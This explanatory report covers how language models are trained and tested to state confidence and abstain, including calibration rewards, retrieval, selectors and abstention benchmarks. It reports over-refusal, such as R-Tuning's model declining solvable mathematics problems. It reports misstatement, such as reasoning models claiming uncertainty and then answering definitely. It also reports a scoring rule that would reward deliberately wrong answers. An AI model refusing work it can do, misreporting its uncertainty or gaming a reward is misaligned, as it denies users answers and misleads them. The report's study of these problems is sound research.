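### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can give its best answer along with the chance that it is right, and let the user or another program decide whether that chance is high enough. A user might accept a 60% chance for the meaning of an acronym but not for a lift's weight limit.

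Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p. The expected value of the squared term is then p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

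p − p(1 − p) = p².

This increases with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. A well-known alternative, which penalises confidence by its logarithm, would undermine that incentive. A model's expected score would be 0 for an answer it knew to be wrong and labelled as 0% likely, but −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right that it labelled honestly, so it would do better to give the wrong answer on purpose.

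The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required two paragraphs of background. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
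|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated calibration error on similar questions. On other subjects, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, about half the untrained model's error.

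The model's resolution was less impressive than its calibration. Its AUROC on similar questions was only 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a user who hid answers below a confidence threshold would still lose many right answers and see many wrong ones.

The method can have other drawbacks. In a second experiment with mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped considerably.

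### Looking things up

Retrieval gives a model information it lacks rather than helping it admit ignorance. Whether it reduces errors depends on how the model uses the documents. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, documents raised the untrained Llama model's share of right answers by nearly 6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 1 point. Both rose because the model declined to answer less often. On MuSiQue, its wrong answers rose from 65% to 73%.

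Retrieval helped the untrained Qwen2.5-7B model much more, cutting its wrong answers from 61% to 47% on average. After Llama was trained with the three-valued reward, retrieval added 13 right answers per 100 questions and slightly reduced its errors. Combining this training with retrieval seems to work better than retrieval alone.

### Asking twice

Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice needs no documents and no further training. It works when wrong answers vary. A model that picks an unknown birthday at random will name the same date twice in only about one in 365 checks, so the check will catch nearly all its errors. But if a model answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten when asked for the capital of Australia, its two answers will both be "Sydney" 81% of the time, and the check will miss the error.

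In the SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues published, the check reduced wrong answers under the closed rubric to about a third of their original number for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and to about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined many more questions than the others, which may have removed the unstable guesses that the check is good at catching.

For each right answer lost, the check avoided about four errors with GPT-5, three with Claude, two and a half with Grok and two with Gemini. It is also slower and more expensive, because the model has to answer every question twice and then compare the answers.

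### Training a second program to choose

Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which answers to show. Nguyen and colleagues' policy based this decision on a model's internal activity. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave their program only the question and the proposed answer, and compared the results with training the answering model itself, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

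The experiment used Qwen3-14B. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. For the baseline, the original model was asked whether each of its answers was true, its confidence was adjusted using 500 other questions, and only answers above the threshold were shown. The new selector was a version of the same model trained on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong.

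On 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 31%, compared with 20% for the baseline. Of the answers it showed, 14.5% were wrong, compared with 23% for the baseline. Per 100 questions, users would have seen about 11 more right answers and no more wrong ones. Showing more answers usually means showing more wrong ones, but the selector avoided this because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Much of its advantage came at the 85% threshold, where the baseline showed only two answers out of 2,000.

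What the selector learned from one set of questions did not transfer well enough to another, NQ-Open, where it did worse. It still beat the baseline there on average, but 43% of the answers it showed were wrong and its score was below zero, so users would have been better off with no answers at all.

Training the answering model with rewards made it abstain much more than stating the threshold did. But the best of the four versions scored below the low-compute baseline on TriviaQA, and the three planned comparisons between versions were inconclusive. The twelve training runs took nearly 24 hours, and the three selector runs took less than two.

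Terven and colleagues point out that such rewards can fail to teach a model when to abstain. If the model answers on every attempt at a question, the threshold lowers all its rewards by the same amount, and comparing each reward with the average across attempts cancels this out. TruthRL's reward has the same limitation, since a model must sometimes abstain to learn that abstaining can earn a higher reward than answering. Wei and colleagues had more success, but they used different models, data and grading, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

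The grading was also imperfect because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A reviewer who checked 150 replies with ChatGPT's help found that 40 the computer had marked wrong were right. Correcting these hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. The study used one model and short English questions, and no other group has replicated it yet.

### How often models decline

The broadest test of abstention is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that had no proper answer. Some rested on a false premise, some were about things nobody knows, and others left out essential information. For example, an owner asked how much of a drug to give a dog and stated the vet's prescribed dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

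The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out missing information. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unanswerable questions and hardly at all on a set of medical ones. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Most surprisingly, two models that developers had trained further to reason step by step abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, which that training had covered. They often invented the missing information, or wrote that they were uncertain and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on ordinary problems but generally worse at abstaining.

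This fits what Shi and colleagues found when they trained models only on solvable problems. It doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the training also rewarded answering. Giving the model a carefully written general instruction made it abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this improves its reasoning about uncertainty.

The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best systems. Another program judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with people 88% of the time. The researchers focused mainly on how often models declined when they should. They checked whether models declined too often by measuring precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high. But when most questions are unanswerable, precision can be high even if a model declines many of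 the answerable ones. For example, a model that declines 80 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 20 answerable ones has a precision of 89%, although it refused half the questions it should have answered.

*AbstentionBench* mostly concerns questions that nobody could answer as written. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses questions that have answers, in fields such as law and medicine, but a particular model may not know them and isn't allowed to search. Its main index penalises wrong answers more than abstentions. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

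This rate can rank models very differently from a simple count of errors, as in the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues collected in February 2026 under the closed rubric and without the check. The last column gives the rate as *AA-Omniscience* defines it, calculated from these results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
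| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini gave the fewest wrong answers, but it has the highest rate in the last column because it almost never declined to answer. Claude has by far the lowest rate, but it gave slightly more wrong answers than Gemini because it knew fewer of the facts. Someone choosing a model for these questions might reasonably prefer Gemini, but the last column shows how readily each model admits ignorance. These figures are from early 2026, and all four companies have since released newer models.

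### Ignorance or a learned phrase

A model can score well on unanswerable questions by saying "I don't know" to everything, much as one of Schnider's patients avoided false recognition by saying "no" to every picture. Training a model to decline can lead it to behave this way.

Wei and colleagues compared their method with R-Tuning, which teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to particular questions. They asked the model each training question 256 times and, if it never answered correctly, trained it to answer "I don't know" to that question. They then tested the trained Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the factual questions it had trained on.

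| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Three-valued reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

For every 100 problems, R-Tuning avoided about 10 errors but lost about 81 right answers. The model had solved 83 of every 100 problems before R-Tuning, so it must have now declined at least 74 that it had previously solved. It had learned to say "I don't know" without learning when that was true. The three-valued reward did not reduce the model's performance in mathematics.

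The difference may come partly from how the two methods use "I don't know". R-Tuning fixes in advance which questions the model should decline, and the model learns to give that reply even if it could now work out the answer. The three-valued reward compares abstaining with the answers the model is currently giving. Wei and colleagues got slightly worse results when they added fixed labels to their method, which they attribute to the model's knowledge changing during training.

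Researchers can test whether a model abstains when it doesn't know by making it answer the questions it declined. If these forced answers are as accurate as the ones it gave freely, its abstentions say nothing about what it knows. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini pass this test on SimpleQA, because they were right far less often on the questions they had declined than on those they had answered freely. A model trained with R-Tuning fails it on school mathematics, at least if the model can still solve the problems it declines.

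A model could also pass by learning which kinds of question are usually hard. It might decline whenever it sees an obscure name, whether or not it knows the answer. A stricter test would keep the question the same and change what the model knows. Researchers could teach a model one obscure person's birthday and leave out another's, then ask for both. If the model's "I don't know" depends on what it knows, it should now give the first birthday and still say "I don't know" when asked for the second.

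Some existing tests come close to this. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the information needed to solve mathematics and science problems but kept the final question. A model that declines only the incomplete version must be responding to what is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved, but their answers often don't state this. Training such models to abstain might therefore connect "I don't know" to a signal they already have, but showing this would still require a test on new subjects.
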